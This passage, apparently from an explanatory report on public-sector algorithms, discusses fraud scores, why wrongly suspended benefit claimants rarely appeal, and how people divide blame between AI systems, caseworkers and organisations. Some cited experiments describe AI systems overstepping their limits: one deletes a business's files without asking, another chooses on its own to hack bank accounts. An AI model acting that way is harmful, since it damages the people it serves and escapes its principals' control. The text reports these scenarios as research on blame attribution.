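Reification means treating something people constructed, such as an estimate or a category, as if it existed independently of them. A fraud score can become reified in small steps. The department's software compares the woman's 0.27 with the cut-off and writes "flagged". A clerk summarises this as "fraud risk" and sends the file to the city's housing office, where an official reads that she *is* a fraud risk. Nobody has lied, but the file no longer shows the cut-off or the 73 per cent chance that she is innocent.

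Passing the flag along can also make a weak suspicion look stronger. Suppose the housing office checks the same address history and also puts her probability of fraud at 27 per cent. It then sees the welfare department's flag and treats it as independent evidence, three times as common among fraudsters as among honest claimants. Her odds of being a fraudster become

(27/73) × 3 = 81/73,

which is a probability of about 53 per cent. She now looks more likely guilty than innocent, although nobody has learned anything new, because the flag came from the same faulty record. If she later gets the welfare department to delete the false house move, the housing office's copy may still say "fraud risk".

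*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) describes how public agencies increasingly allocate scarce resources by assessing people's "deservingness" or "risk level". These terms make it easy to mistake the result of a calculation for a property of the person.

In the US child-welfare system, for example, nobody can directly observe a "risk of future child maltreatment", as *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) explains. Developers therefore train algorithms to predict substitutes, such as whether somebody will refer the family to the agency again or whether the child will enter foster care within two years. Both depend partly on what neighbours, teachers and officials do. A closely watched family may get a second referral because more people are watching. A "high risk" label in the file reads like a finding about the parents, even though it is partly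 a forecast of the agency's own behaviour.

*Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022), also about child welfare, objects to treating risk as static, since the things that endanger or protect a child change over time. It also warns against feeding caseworkers' notes into algorithms, because the notes contain their own biases. If a caseworker's notes repeat an old score, that score could enter a later algorithm as new evidence.

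A parent contesting an algorithm's prediction can hardly prove that she will never harm her child. She could much more easily show that the last referral came from a vindictive former partner, or that she has since left a violent home. To do so, she would need to know what the algorithm predicted, from which facts, and when.

### Is the score a fetish?

A good explanation may not stop people from reifying a system, because reification may not be a misunderstanding. In anthropology, a fetish is an object that people make and then treat as having power of its own. In *Algorithms as fetish*, Thomas, Nafus and Sherman (2018) draw on the anthropologist David Graeber and on fieldwork with computer-vision professionals to argue that fetishes are not a sign of confused thinking, but closer to agreements between people that have taken the form of an object.

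On this view, the caseworker may know who chose the cut-off and still treat the score as something that stops payments, because his manager and the auditors treat it that way and the software is set up that way. He is right, in a sense, since a score of 0.27 does stop payments in that office. Teaching him how the model works wouldn't change this unless the office also changed what people do with the score.

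A fixed score can also draw attention away from the people who still have discretion. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, borrow an example from Michel Crozier's studies of French organisations. A state-owned monopoly had rigid rules for its factories, but the rules couldn't specify when a machine would break down or exactly how to repair it. Only the maintenance workers could fix the machines, which gave them power that didn't appear in the rules. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that human discretion in algorithmic systems is likewise concentrated wherever uncertainty remains, and that it is easy to miss because formal rules look impartial.

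In the benefits office, the model may treat identical records identically, but a clerk decides whether two spellings of one address count as a move. A claimant who challenges only the formula in her appeal could overlook the clerk's decision that cost her the rent money.

### The case for a system people can point to

Claimants would probably be worse off if departments made their systems less conspicuous. Suppose the department had no model, but its caseworkers had picked up a habit of distrusting people who move house a lot. The habit has no name, version or written cut-off. A claimant sees only her own decision and a letter about "insufficient evidence", so she can't learn that the habit exists. A tribunal can overturn her suspension, but it can't tell the department to switch the habit off, and nobody knows how many other people it has affected.

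If the same prejudice is in version 3.2 of a fraud model, she can do much more to contest the decision, because the model can be rerun and a caseworker's thinking can't. Someone can delete the false house move, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again. Suppose each recorded move multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.5. Without the false move, her odds fall from 27/73, or about 0.37, to about 0.25. That gives a score of 0.20, which is below the cut-off, so she should have been paid.

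A version number also makes it possible to link cases. If version 3.2 turns out to count spelling variants as house moves, the department can find every claimant it suspended using that version and reopen their claims. Colorado's rules on disclosing a system's name and version could help outsiders link cases too. The Court of Appeal could consider dozens of convictions together because they all involved the Post Office's Horizon software. But for years, knowing the software's name was little help to defendants who couldn't see the Post Office's records of its faults.

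A system's name also has to identify the model that made the decision. "Casey, our digital fraud officer" gives a claimant somebody to be angry with, as do the names some firms give their AI employees. But if the department replaces the model and keeps the name, she can't tell which model suspended her claim.

Monahan's *Algorithmic Fetishism* describes people who want to open the black box as fetishists. It warns that searching for hidden code can become a pleasure in itself, drawing critics further into technical detail while they put off intervening. A claimant facing eviction probably needs the address history and somebody with the power to correct it, not the source code.

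So the useful question about a record is what a claimant could do with it:

| What the file contains | What it lets her do |
|---|---|
| "Fraud risk" | Deny it |
| A score of 0.27 and a cut-off of 0.25 | Point out that most people with her score are innocent, and ask who chose the cut-off |
| The score, its date, the model version and the facts it used | Correct a false fact, show that circumstances have changed, and ask for a new score |
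| All of these, plus who received a copy | Get the correction to everyone who relied on the old score |

All the rows are concrete, but the first makes a challenge harder because it puts a conclusion in fixed form and removes the means of tracing where it came from. The details in the later rows help because each leads to something a person can check or change. The robot experiments can't test this, since their participants had no decision to appeal. Researchers could test it directly by planting an error in the records of several hundred volunteers, giving half of them only a flag and the other half the full entry, and counting how many in each group got the error corrected.

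## Are people less likely to challenge a decision they think a machine made?

A detailed record of a fraud score doesn't help a claimant who never challenges the decision. Thinking a machine made the decision may discourage her from appealing, but people fail to appeal for many other reasons, most of which apply equally when a human decides.

### What a challenge requires

To challenge her suspension, the claimant has to know that somebody made a decision about her, and on what grounds. She needs someone to contact and some hope that the outcome could change. She must also be able to cope with the process, which may involve hours on the phone and the fear of annoying the office that pays her rent.

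Small losses at each step add up. Suppose 95 per cent of wrongly suspended claimants realise that the department made a decision, 70 per cent of those understand the grounds, 85 per cent of those find someone to address, 65 per cent of those think an appeal might work, and 68 per cent of those can manage the effort. The share who appeal is then

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.68 ≈ 0.25.

Three-quarters of innocent claimants never appeal, although no step stops more than 35 per cent of the people who reach it.

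She could appeal without knowing the grounds, but she would have little to argue. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that a decision is harder to contest when a human makes it on a machine's recommendation, because the affected person also needs to understand what the human did with that recommendation. If the caseworker studied the tenancy agreement and still suspended her, she has to answer his reasoning, but if he approved the suggestion without opening her file, she may only need to show that the house move never happened. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) counts such false information as grounds for changing a decision if correcting it would change the result.

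Knowing the grounds for a decision isn't enough to challenge it effectively. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research and regulation concentrate on unexplained decisions and pay far less attention to cases where people lack evidence, forums, standards or remedies. Under the paper's definition, a tribunal that demanded impossible proof or couldn't restore a payment would be a failure, even though claimants could formally appeal to it.

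### The same suspension in two letters

The department's original letter reads, "The system has determined that your claim does not meet the conditions for payment." It could instead have written, "We suspended your payment using a cut-off we set." The two wordings probably affect some of the requirements for a challenge more than others:

| What the claimant needs | "The system has determined..." | "We suspended your payment..." |
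|---|---|---|
| To know that somebody made a decision | Sounds like a finding about her claim | Makes clear that the department acted |
| To know the grounds | Implies that she broke a condition, without naming one | Mentions a cut-off, but not her score or the house move |
| Someone to address | Nobody | The department, though no named person |
| To believe the outcome can change | Sounds final | People can move a cut-off they set, though perhaps not for her |
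| To afford the effort | No difference | No difference |

These are only predictions. If the "system" wording cut the share who find someone to address from 85 to 75 per cent, and the share who think an appeal might work from 65 to 50 per cent, about 17 per cent of innocent claimants would appeal instead of 25. But neither wording gives a deadline or a telephone number, and a "system" letter with a short appeal form could easily produce more appeals than a "we" letter without one.

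The "we" letter also differs in two ways, since it names the decision-maker and reveals the cut-off. A fair test would need four letters, with "the system" and "we" each appearing both with and without the cut-off. The cut-off may well matter more than the pronoun. In an experiment with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found that giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. Sufficiently individualised reasons largely removed the difference in perceived fairness between the two.

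A letter that seems fairer could reduce appeals, which isn't necessarily bad. If the department gave specific reasons, a woman who hadn't moved would spot the mistake in "because you moved house in March", while someone who had hidden a second income might see no point in arguing with a letter that cited it. Better reasons could therefore bring more appeals from innocent claimants and fewer from the rest, without changing the total.

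### Less outrage at discriminating algorithms

People may challenge machines' decisions less because machines seem to make them less angry. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told Americans about a technology company that hired almost no women. In the story, either a human-resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm had systematically given women's applications lower ratings. Among the 770 people in the analysis, average outrage was 73 out of 100 when the human discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. People also saw the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice (59 against 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage.

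Bigman and colleagues first recruited 240 people and found no significant difference (p = 0.098), so they added more participants. Extending a study after a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely. But they registered the extension, and five further studies of race, age and gender discrimination found the same pattern. The largest, with 1,503 people in the UK, found a gap of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 in the American study. The effect is probably real but modest.

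The explanation is less certain. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference abstract by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reported four studies with 1,252 people, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing.

An average outrage of 61 out of 100 is still far from indifference. The participants were also observers, not women the company had rejected. Observers' anger matters most for challenges that one person can't mount alone, such as a newspaper investigation or a campaign against the fraud model. The suspended claimant's complaint is also different, because she can be furious about a house move that never happened without thinking that anyone is prejudiced against her.

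### Fairness ratings and appeals

Researchers have studied whether people think automated decisions are fair much more often than whether people appeal them. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people a fictional loan approval process, with or without explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations improved ratings of how fairly the process informed applicants, and a right to contest improved ratings of how fair the procedure was. They found no evidence that human oversight improved either rating.

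The exploratory results are more worrying for appeals, because participants could give low ratings to their chance to be heard and their influence over the outcome even when the process included an appeal. A right to appeal may therefore make a process look fairer to people who doubt that an appeal would achieve much.

Fairness ratings are a poor predictor of whether people will appeal. A claimant who considers the process unfair might not appeal because she can't afford a dispute, while another who thinks the fraud model is reasonable might appeal because it used the wrong address.

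### What people say they would do

Few studies have directly tested whether people appeal, and most of the evidence concerns their intentions. The closest match to the benefit letter is an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reported in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) surveyed 5,000 people chosen to represent the US population. Participants read about an unemployed person who was entitled to benefits but lost them because either an AI algorithm or agency officials had flagged the application as potentially fraudulent. They then imagined being in that position.

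Of those who read about the algorithm, 70 per cent called the process unfair, compared with 41.5 per cent of those who read about officials. Among the people who called it unfair, these shares said they would be likely to take each course:

| Course of action | Algorithm | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| File a complaint or appeal | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Join a class action | 61.1% | 55.8% |
| File a lawsuit | 43.4% | 41.0% |
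| Take no action | 23.8% | 32.6% |

All the differences except the one for lawsuits are statistically significant, and they all show more challenges to the algorithm. But the table no longer compares randomly assigned groups, because it leaves out everyone who didn't call the process unfair. People who object even to human officials may be unusually ready to complain, in which case these figures understate the algorithm's effect.

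Among everyone who read about the algorithm, 61 per cent both called the process unfair and expected to appeal (0.70 × 0.872), compared with 33 per cent of those who read about officials. This compares randomly assigned groups, but it exaggerates the difference in total appeals, since people can also appeal when a fair process gets their case wrong. If 70 per cent of those in each group who did not call the process unfair would also appeal, the totals are about 82 per cent for the algorithm and 74 per cent for officials. On that assumption, people were somewhat more willing to appeal against the algorithm.

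There are good reasons not to take the percentages literally. In the algorithm group, 87.2 per cent expected to appeal and 23.8 per cent expected to do nothing, so at least 11 per cent expected both. Ticking a box also takes little effort, and participants knew that the applicant was entitled to the money. A real claimant told that her claim "does not meet the conditions" may wonder whether she did something wrong. A second scenario described a well-qualified job applicant whose rejection involved no obvious error. Only 48.5 per cent of those who called the algorithm's process unfair expected to complain or appeal, compared with 46.0 per cent of those who called the human process unfair, and the difference wasn't significant. Being sure of a mistake may matter much more than who made it, although the scenarios also differed in what was at stake.

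The public may also be bad at imagining a claimant's position. In Dong's study of 3,249 people in the US and UK, benefit claimants were less willing than others to accept AI in welfare decisions, and non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were.

### The opposite result

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found that people reacted less negatively to an unfavourable decision when it came from an AI system rather than a manager. Across six experiments, 2,794 participants imagined workplace situations such as a colleague taking credit for their work. They thought a decision against them was fairer if it came from the AI system, which they saw as less emotional, but they thought a decision in their favour was fair whether a manager or the AI system had made it. Reminding participants that AI can be biased weakened the difference in perceived fairness.

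In a summary for managers, Chao and Choi (2026) write that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" a negative decision by AI. This claim goes further than the experimental evidence. The experiments measured whether people would accept an outcome without challenging it ("decision acceptance"), but in imagined disputes. The one behavioural experiment used task performance as a stand-in for future engagement with the organisation, rather than counting appeals.

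The two sets of results may be compatible. An employee in a dispute with a colleague has reason to fear that the manager has a favourite, and letting a machine decide removes that worry. Someone wrongly accused of benefit fraud is probably more worried about a factual mistake. Participants in the RAND experiment drew a similar distinction. They were more likely to expect too many incorrect decisions from the algorithm than from officials (72 against 56 per cent), but about equally likely to suspect the algorithm and officials of bias against certain groups (47 against 44 per cent).

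If this explanation is right, the phrase "the system has determined" would discourage appeals most where people distrust the officials. A claimant who thinks her caseworker dislikes her might find the phrase reassuring and decide not to appeal, even though the caseworker approved the suspension. The explanation is only a hypothesis because the experiments also differed in their participants, the stakes and how obvious the error was.

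### When people ask for a human

Distrust of machines can lead people to challenge a decision. In three experiments, Huang, Suri and Sénécal (2025, *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes*) found that consumers were more likely to turn to a human to change a bad outcome when it came from an AI system than when it came from a human. The consumers expected a human to be easier to persuade. The effect weakened when the firm told them that AI and humans reached similar outcomes.

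The same belief could also suppress appeals. A claimant who thinks that nobody can argue with a computer will ask for a person if the letter gives a caseworker's phone number. If it gives only a reference code, she may conclude that there is nobody to persuade. So algorithm aversion might increase appeals when claimants can reach a person and reduce them when they can't. An experiment that always offers participants a human would not detect the reduction.

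The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reported that over 73 per cent of the 2,122 American adults in a Johns Hopkins University survey wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in areas including medicine, court and benefits.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how strongly job seekers prefer human involvement in hiring decisions. They had 1,919 American job seekers choose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. Having a human make the final decision raised the chance that someone chose a system by about 27 percentage points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent of qualified applicants. Offering human re-review after a rejection raised it by about 16 points.

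The value job seekers placed on re-review barely changed with the error rate. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in a system that made three times as many. Wang and colleagues think people may value an appeal partly because it treats them with respect. But they also note that applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many errors. If so, the claimant may be less willing to use one. The appeals in these choices were free, and nobody had to file one.

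The finding that a human decision-maker matters seems to conflict with the loan experiment, where human oversight made no detectable difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that people care more about who decides than about who supervises. If so, telling the claimant that "a caseworker approved the suspension" may do little to reassure her unless she believes the caseworker could have refused.

### Why appeal rates can't settle it

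Figures on actual appeals come from social media, where platforms use both software and human moderators to remove posts. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons and colleagues, 2021) describes Myers West's survey of 519 users about content moderation. Of these, 230 had appealed, and many had struggled because the platform gave no instructions or never replied. Another 245 chose not to appeal, some because they didn't know how or didn't expect a response.

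About 48 per cent of those 475 people appealed, but this doesn't show whether blaming a machine stopped anyone from appealing. Users often can't tell whether software or a moderator removed a post. A platform that hides its appeal form will get few appeals whoever users think made the decision. Comparing appeal rates for automated and human decisions wouldn't solve the problem, because organisations tend to automate simpler and less important cases, which people have less reason to contest.

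A department could isolate the effect by randomly sending claimants one of two letters, both with full appeal instructions, that differed only in whether the decision was attributed to a person or a machine. It would need about 1,100 claimants per letter to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the appeal rate from 25 to 20 per cent.

It would also have to look beyond the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose that each letter goes to 1,000 suspended claimants, of whom 300 are innocent, and that the tribunal always gets the answer right. If the "system" letter discourages everyone except those who are sure of their case, the results might be:

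| | "We" letter | "System" letter |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent claimants who appeal | 120 | 80 |
| Other claimants who appeal | 80 | 20 |
| Appeals that succeed | 60% | 80% |
| Innocent claimants who stay suspended | 180 | 220 |

Forty more innocent people have lost their payments because they didn't appeal, though neither the fraud model nor the tribunal has changed. A manager who saw only the appeals' success rates might conclude that the model had got worse or that the tribunal had become more generous.

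## Who is blamed when the machine is seen as the decider?

Suppose the claimant wins her appeal because her record listed a house move that never happened. By then she has lost her home, and a local newspaper asks whose fault it was.

The answer depends on whether the newspaper is asking about causes, blame or liability. The suspension had several causes: the false entry, the weight the model gives to house moves, the cut-off of 0.25 and the caseworker's approval. If any one of them had been missing, the department would have paid her. People usually blame someone only if that person could have known better and acted differently, so a clerk who faithfully copied a landlord's mistake helped cause the suspension but is hardly to blame for it. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer has to pay for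 an employee's negligence.

People can blame a fraud model for a suspension it caused, but the model can't be liable, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. If a jury thinks a third of the fault lies with the model, someone else has to pay that third of the damages, or the claimant doesn't receive it.

People can also judge cause and responsibility differently. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 people play a game for money with a human, a robot and a computer in turn, arranged so that they won less than they expected. People who thought the robot more capable of planning and thinking tended to see it as less of a cause of the poor result, relative to themselves. Those who thought it more capable of feeling tended to hold it more responsible. Neither pattern appeared for the computer. These are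 correlations in a small sample, but they suggest that a caseworker who is impressed by a model might see himself as the cause of its mistake.

### Too little blame or too much

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody is to blame for what some machines do. The argument is that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the specification in the manual determines who had control. The operator is responsible for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for departures from the specification. But a machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither can predict what it will do.

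In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of what they do.

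Matthias rejects the reply that manufacturers can foresee errors statistically, because statistics can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. For a welfare department, the reply is stronger than he allows, because the managers who chose the cut-off can answer for the rate of wrongful suspensions it produces, even if they can't know which claimants are innocent. Matthias also had in mind machines that learn during use, which the fraud model doesn't do.

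Other gaps may remain even if somebody deserves blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises a typology by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, which adds cases where nobody can explain why something happened and cases where nobody was in a position to prevent it. A department's managers could deserve blame for the cut-off even if nobody there can tell the claimant why she scored 0.27.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the technology and the people behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

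One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed misleadingly full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. In 2018, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators then reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking didn't operate while Uber's software was driving.

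*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a harmful combination of drugs, people blame the nurse for not catching it.

These cases show that crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians, who couldn't have known that the machine was malfunctioning. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault after months of inquiries. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Wrongful suspensions usually come to light slowly, which should help the caseworker. But he signed every one of them, and he had a file that he could in principle have checked.

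Matthias and Elish could both be right about the same suspension, because Matthias asks whom people can justly blame and Elish asks whom they do blame. Perhaps nobody had enough control to deserve blame, but the caseworker is blamed anyway. Treating the model as the decider could also make people more likely to wrongly excuse the department, or to wrongly blame the caseworker for supervising the model carelessly.

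### Giving the machine a personality

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether people who see a mind in an AI system blame it more and blame the humans involved less. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as software that labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI system, its programmer, the company and the government, and assigned the AI system about 8 per cent on average. The AI system's share was about 4 percentage points higher, and the company's about 3 percentage points lower, for each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind.

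That study was correlational, so in the second one Joo varied the description of the AI system. The 163 participants read about a system that either decided the order of Covid vaccinations or censored news. Some read a plain description, while others read one that gave the system a personality. The vaccination system, for instance, was Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. This time people rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. The personality raised the AI system's average rating from 2.4 to 3.0 but didn't lower anyone else's. The company's average rating rose slightly, from 5.6 to 6.0, a difference that could easily be chance.

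The third study returned to dividing 100 per cent. An AI system had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and 101 people read about either a plain system or "Tony", who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions:

| Share of responsibility | Plain AI system | "Tony" |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
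| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The changes for the AI system and the company are significant only on one-tailed tests (p = 0.04 and 0.045), which check for a difference in one direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would give about 0.08 and 0.09. The format also guarantees that another party's share of the blame falls when the AI system's rises. So the three studies give fairly consistent evidence that people blame a machine somewhat more when it has a personality, and weak evidence that they blame the company less.

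The management team is most like the caseworker, since it worked with the algorithm to make the final decisions about which videos were safe. People who read about the plain system gave the team the largest share of the blame, and Tony's personality barely reduced that share. If the company's lower share is real, the humanlike description reduced blame for the distant organisation but barely reduced it for the people closest to the decision, much as Elish would predict. The team did have real authority over the videos, though, so it may have deserved its share.

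### Where the machine's share goes

A court can't assign a share of the fault to an AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on what people do when they learn this. In the experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, or an AI system that deleted a business's files. They first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user who had prompted the system, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system isn't a legal person, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

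Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) put some fault on the AI system at least once. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the files without asking, and put no separate blame on the company behind it because the company hadn't been directly involved. Another blamed the system but pointed out that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed.

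Three participants began with identical allocations in a case about a leaked manuscript, and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First allocation, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second allocation, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | Not available |
| Second allocation, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Not available |
| Second allocation, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not available |

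Participant A gave the AI system's whole 15 per cent share of the blame to the deployer. If that is what people should do, B misplaced 8 points by giving them to the victim and user, and C misplaced 25. By this standard, some of the AI system's share was misplaced in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed it (73 per cent).

But B may have kept the other three parties in proportion. Without the AI system, their shares add up to 85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives 12, 47 and 41. If proportional scaling is the right standard, B's verdict shows no leakage, but C's still does, because 25 and 45 per cent exceed the scaled shares of 12 and 41. By this standard, 26 of 95 verdicts showed leakage, or 27 per cent. This excludes two verdicts that put all the fault on the AI system, which left nothing to scale. The 27 per cent and the 73 per cent found by the first standard add up to 100 only by coincidence,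 since every verdict that shows leakage by the second standard also shows it by the first.

The data can't settle which standard to use, because that is a moral and legal question. American courts often use proportional scaling when one of several wrongdoers can't pay. But a bankrupt company is a separate party responsible for its own actions, whereas the fraud model is a tool the department used. If a jury gave the benefit claimant 10 per cent of the fault for not checking her record, the fact that nobody can sue the model wouldn't make her any more careless, so the stricter standard seems right in her case.

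If the harm is valued at $100,000 and the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, the victim can recover $90,000 under A's verdict and $75,000 under C's, even though the victim behaved the same way in both cases.

Leakage was still the exception overall. Only a quarter of all verdicts blamed the AI system, so the 71 that leaked are about 18 per cent of the total, and the 26 about 7 per cent. Everyone also answered in the same order, so some of the shift in blame may reflect second thoughts. Measuring these would have required a group that divided the fault a second time with the AI system still available.

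Nguyen and colleagues propose protecting victims by letting them collect everything they are owed from either a careless deployer or a careless user. That would help when fault shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim, as it did in C's verdict. The researchers later taught some participants rules of this kind, but few changed their verdicts in ways that affected who could collect.

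### Sharing a task with a machine

In four experiments with 1,801 people, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people held a human worker more responsible for a mistake, not less, when the worker was teamed with an AI. The experiments are reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Participants imagined a two-member team that processed bank loans. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member was at fault. Some participants imagined being on the team, and others judged a stranger who was.

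People gave the human more responsibility when the human's partner was an AI system than when it was a colleague, by 7 to about 14 points out of 100. In the first experiment, people assigned themselves 48 points when paired with an AI system and 41 when paired with a colleague. They still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI system, but they put even more on a colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. People saw the AI system as less free to choose than a colleague, and in the second experiment this statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. How much mind people saw in their teammate didn't explain the effect. This may not contradict Joo, because Joo's questions about mind asked whether the AI system could make intentional decisions, and the description of Tony stated that he could. Tony's apparent freedom to choose may have mattered,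 rather than personal details such as his guitar.

### Who chose the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decided for itself. In their scenarios, the system hacks bank accounts after talking to a user. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI system's at 47. When the user had asked it only to "generate money quickly" and it chose hacking by itself, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI system. The ratings hardly changed when the AI system also chose the goal.

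A vague request is less wrong than an order to commit a crime, so the user's lower rating in the second case isn't scapegoating. People also didn't treat the machine as fully equivalent to a person. A human who hacked the accounts after an equally vague suggestion from an AI system received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that did the same thing.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI system. Participants rated the developer as a major cause of the harm, even when the system itself had chosen to hack. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but left those of the AI system largely unchanged. This is evidence against the fear that people will assign all the responsibility to an autonomous machine. However, the developer in these stories had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Matthias could reply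 that such a developer had plenty of control, and that responsibility is harder to assign when the developer did everything right.

In a final, less reassuring variation, the researchers described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The blame participants gave the user for the vague request then fell from 50 to 28. They rated each party separately, so blaming another party more did not require blaming the user less. A department might similarly reduce the blame it receives by explaining that "the scoring engine passed the case to the payment module", although nobody has tested this on benefit decisions.

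All these experiments used imagined events. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations while an AI system limited their options to six, four, two or one. The number of options made no difference to how responsible they held the AI system or its developer, so people don't necessarily blame a machine more when it narrows their choices.

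### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they compared, whom participants could blame, and how they answered:

| Experiments | Comparison | Who could get the blame | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo | AI system with or without a personality | AI system, company, programmer, government, sometimes a management team | Shares of 100% in two studies, separate ratings in one |
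| Nguyen and colleagues | Before and after ruling out the AI system | Victim, deployer, user, at first the AI system | Shares of 100% |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | AI teammate or human teammate | The two teammates only | A slider between the two |
| Carro and Lagnado | Who chose the goal and the means, and who else was involved | User, AI system, sometimes the developer | Separate ratings |

Measuring blame by separate ratings or by shares of a total can reverse a result. In Joo's second study, the company's average fault rating rose with the AI system's personality. But if the ratings are converted into shares of the total fault, with a rating of 1 counted as no fault, the company's share falls slightly, from 31.3 to 30.7 per cent, because the other parties' ratings rose too. Neither change is statistically reliable, but together they show that the same answers can make a company look more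 or less blamed. Shares better match the task of a court that has to divide damages, while separate ratings are closer to public opinion, since people can be angry with the model, the managers and the caseworker at once.

The results of blame studies also depend on whom participants are allowed to blame. Nyilasy and colleagues gave participants no way to blame the bank or the company that sold the AI system. A participant who thought the bank had bought a bad system could only choose between the two teammates. The results therefore show how people divide responsibility within a team, but not whether the team draws blame away from the organisation.

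Some managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment took less responsibility when the AI system had the title of employee. This seems to conflict with the results from the loan teams, probably because the comparisons differed. The managers were comparing an AI employee with an AI tool, whereas the loan teams paired a person with either an AI system or a colleague. A caseworker might feel most responsible beside a plain scoring program, somewhat less beside Casey, and least beside a human fraud specialist, which would fit both sets of results.

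In the loan experiments, people assigned themselves about 8 to 10 points less blame than they assigned a stranger in the same position, but having an AI teammate raised the human's share by a similar amount in both cases. However, none of the participants risked dismissal. A real caseworker facing a disciplinary hearing has a strong motive to blame the model, and an imagined audit can't reproduce that motive.

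The scenarios also differed in how clearly they identified the person who made the important choice. Participants in the loan experiments didn't know who had made it, and fell back on the assumption that humans have more freedom than machines. The bank-hacking stories did identify the person, and participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the means. In a newspaper, "Casey suspended her payments" presents the choice as the model's, while "managers set the cut-off at 0.25, knowing that most people just above it were innocent" presents it as the department's. Going by these experiments, the detail about who set the cut-off is likely to affect the department's share of the blame more than the name Casey does.

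## Can an organisation avoid responsibility by saying the algorithm decided?

When the newspaper calls, the department's press officer could reply that the system made a mistake. That may well be true, since the model counted a house move that never happened. But that reply alone doesn't explain why the department used the model, why it chose that cut-off, or why its caseworker had ninety seconds per claim.

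### The computer as scapegoat

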